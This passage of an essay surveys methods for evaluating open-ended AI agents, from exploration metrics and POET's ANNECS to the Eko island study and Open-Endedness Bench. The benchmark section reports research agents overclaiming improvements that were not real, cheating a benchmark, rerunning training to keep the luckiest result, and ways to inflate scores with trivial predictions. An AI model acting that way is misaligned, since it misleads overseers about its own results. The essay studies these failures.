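Adults scored higher on average than children on every measure except breadth, and higher than the novelty-seeking and variety-seeking agents on all five measures. The agents trained on achievements did about as well as adults on mean achievement, the measure most like their own reward. Agents needed over 100 times as many game steps as people to reach similar levels. The agents were small learning programs trained from scratch, so these gaps are weak evidence about present-day agents built on language models.

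Some good players built on what they had already made, while others preferred to try many unrelated things. Among adults, breadth and depth were not significantly correlated. To produce a single ranking, an examiner would have to decide how to weight depth against breadth.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment also reached more achievements, which Lidayan and colleagues take as a sign that these measures could guide the training of better explorers. Part of this correlation arises because they included the player's inventory in each state, so anyone who made a pickaxe automatically entered states that other players couldn't reach. Lidayan and colleagues also added up empowerment over all states and treated untried actions as giving little control, which favours players who have seen more. The agents trained to maximise entropy had lower entropy than the other trained agents, possibly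 because their training used a different description of the states.

The human players may have brought their own goals. Of the children, 77% had played Minecraft, as had 54% of the adults, and Minecraft players know to start by cutting down a tree. Among ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who voiced goals more often ("I need meat!") reached more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. Lidayan and colleagues call this result preliminary. It suggests that players could also be scored on whether they achieve the goals they announce, but a player could raise that score by announcing only easy ones.

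### Counting problems that the system invents

Some programs invent the problems they solve. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes one that generates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Its measure of progress is the "accumulated number of novel environments created and solved" (ANNECS). A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for all the walkers so far, and if some walker eventually crosses it. The system therefore gets no credit for repeating itself.

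In runs of 60,000 iterations, the original program's ANNECS count levelled off after about 20,000, while the enhanced version's kept rising. The original could describe only a few kinds of obstacle, such as stumps and gaps, and it gradually ran out of new ones. ANNECS therefore partly measures how much variety the world allows. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) reads a rising count as a sign of "novel and interesting" environments, but the count shows only that the courses were new to the walkers and that the walkers could complete them.

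The count also depends on where the designers set the limits for "too easy" and "too hard". Suppose two systems each produce a walker that can jump a six-metre gap. If one system's limits allow small increases in width and the other's allow only large ones, the first might get there in fifty steps and the second in five. The first would then have ten times the count for the same ability.

The count also covers all the walkers together. They tended to specialise, so a count of 80 could come from many walkers that each cross a few courses. But the courses were not trivial. With the same amount of computation, standard training methods applied directly to courses from the middle and end of a run did much worse than the program that had invented them.

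### Surprising but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, judge a system by its effect on an observer. They call a system open-ended if what it produces is both *novel* and *learnable* to that observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t. The output is novel if, for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with

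$$\mathbf{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbf{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

and learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

$$\mathbf{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbf{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

Suppose an agent builds one structure a day. After five days, an observer predicts the tenth structure with an error of 0.3 and the twentieth with an error of 0.5, so the later structure is harder for her to predict. After nine days, her error for the tenth has fallen to 0.2, so seeing more of the agent's structures has helped her predict it.

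This definition rules out the television. Static stops being novel once the observer has learned how often each pattern appears. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of static stays surprising, but it isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

Whether an agent's output counts as interesting depends on the observer. In one of Hughes and colleagues' examples, a system designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering finds them new and instructive, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them. The result also depends on how the observer measures her prediction errors. If an agent builds shapes from blocks and always uses twelve, an observer who predicts only the number of blocks will find no novelty, however strange the shapes become. Hughes and colleagues treat the observer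 as a free parameter but give priority to human observers, because they want output that is valuable to people.

Their discussion of Wikipedia shows how a system could count as open-ended without discovering anything. If someone reads the articles in a suitable order, each new topic may surprise her and still build on earlier ones, until she starts to forget what she has read. Until then, an agent that recited the articles in that order would be open-ended to her.

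The definition also classifies an agent as open-ended or not over a period of time, rather than measuring its ability. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent trained in a later version of XLand, was open-ended for about a month before its novelty levelled off. If two agents both stay open-ended for a month, the definition can't be used to tell which is more capable.

### Testing what free activity taught

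An examiner can also let the agent act freely, then test it on goals it had no reason to expect. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, did this with 13 copies of an agent called Eko, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their written notes.

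The agents had no assigned task, but their instructions weren't neutral. One file described them as curious and easily bored, and another contained a request to record techniques they had learned. They climbed, stacked cubes, bowled with the rock and ran experiments. One agent drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four goals, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 identical agents that had no notes.

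| Goal | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers. To build more, an agent had to know that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other goals stayed the same. This is good evidence that the agent had learned something specific and that this knowledge was stored in its notes.

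Some notes made the agents perform worse. One agent built taller towers after it lost a note that said, falsely, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Another agent's note helped with one goal but hurt with another. It recorded that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the designers of the island hadn't known. Without the note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of one to land a block on the highest point, but it did better when the goal was to get more objects up there.

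The comparison shows that the agents learned something in the 30 hours. It doesn't show that they learned more from free activity than they would have from set exercises, because no group spent 30 hours on those. The four goals also favour agents that build or climb. The agent that drew figures never went onto a raised platform, so it was badly prepared for getting objects onto the highest point, and no goal tested drawing.

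### Scoring how an agent treats evidence

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores how an agent handles evidence and ignores its results. Ther​ecord of a run is turned into a graph that links the agent's claims to its actions. A language model picks out the claims and actions and has to quote the record for each. A program then discards any quotation that doesn't match the record word for word. A claim earns credit only if the agent took an action that tested it.

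Most of the scores have the form

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{opportunities taken}}{\text{opportunities offered}}$$

Every experiment gives the agent an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run, 33 of 59 checks (0.56) changed the status of one of the agent's claims, and the agent read and judged the results of 30 of 62 experiments (0.48) without later withdrawing its verdict, so its score for experiments was 0.52. Shi and colleagues also score whether the agent's beliefs rest on evidence, whether it repairs or explains ideas that fail, and whether it avoids manipulating the evaluation. They don't combine the four scores, and they don't count a measure with fewer than five opportunities.

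They applied the method to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. In every run, the agent had an assigned research task, such as improving a small language model or a chip design. It could choose which ideas to try but not what counted as an improvement.

Shi and colleagues checked the agents' verdicts where the benchmarks had logged the true results. Only 16% of claimed improvements were real in a contest to speed up language model training, and 29% in chip design. In chip design, experiments on which the agent gave no verdict beat the previous best 31% of the time, so a claim of success was no evidence of a real improvement. In the training contest, 60% of follow-up experiments built on a gain that wasn't real.

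This check needs an agreed measure of improvement, so nobody could repeat it on an agent like Eko drawing a sailboat. The four process scores don't need such a measure, so an examiner could use them to mark down the agent that believed throwing blocks was better than placing them, if it had ignored evidence against this.

These scores have loopholes too. An agent can earn more credit by writing down more of its reasoning. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.08 for experiments on the language-model tasks, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5, but even a model that reasons carefully scores low if its record leaves out the reasoning. An agent might also raise its score by writing down trivial predictions and testing each one. Shi and colleagues designed defences against several such tricks, but haven't tested the method on agents that were trying to raise their scores.

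The score for manipulation has some independent support. It flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which a benchmark's own auditors had found cheating. It flagged 23 runs in total, but it also covers kinds of rule-breaking that the auditors' rulings didn't, such as repeating a training run and keeping the luckiest result.

### Does every score bring in a target of its own?

A sceptic could say that none of these researchers has scored an agent by its own goals. They have replaced a stated target with one they chose themselves, such as visiting many states, gaining control or surprising a human. Once a developer trains an agent on such a score, as Lidayan and colleagues did with two of theirs, raising the score becomes a task like any other.

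*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores a household agent that sets its own subgoals. Part of the score is how much the agent's actions serve seven values, weighted by a personality that the researchers assign. Suppose that tidying adds 5 points of order and reading adds 8 points of stimulation. With weights of 0.9 for order and 0.1 for stimulation, tidying is worth 4.5 and reading 0.8. If the weights are swapped, tidying is worth 0.5 and reading 7.2. The score therefore depends on the researchers' choice of what is worth doing, even though the agent chooses its own subgoals. The researchers also have to reduce the credit for repetition, because otherwise an agent could collect points by cleaning a table that is already clean.

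The sceptic is right that no score is neutral, but some scores restrict an agent much less than others. A driving examiner can fail someone for running a red light because the rule applies wherever the driver is going. Similarly, an agent that wants to build a tower and one that wants to draw a butterfly both do better if they notice when a method has failed. A standard for conduct like this restricts an agent less than a goal does, and it applies to a far wider range of agents than a list of achievements does.

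Testing an agent's claims still applies a standard that somebody has chosen, and that standard suits inquiry better than other activities. An agent that arranges cubes because it likes the pattern may make no claims to test. Shi and colleagues' method would then give no score. This is more accurate than a zero, but it leaves the examiner with nothing to report, since the absence of false claims is not evidence of ability.

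Variety has a different defence, which is that it sometimes goes with success at goals people care about. On 9 of 10 tasks in Shi and colleagues' data, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. That is a reason to count new ideas in research of this kind. For other work, an examiner would need to check the link again, as Cloos and colleagues did by setting goals of their own after 30 hours of free activity. Weinbaum and Veitas, who objected to tests with given goals, offered no standard for what is worth noticing, and neither conduct nor variety supplies one. If one agent spent its time learning to climb and another learning to draw, they could score the same on both measures, and the examiner would have to say which skill she wanted.
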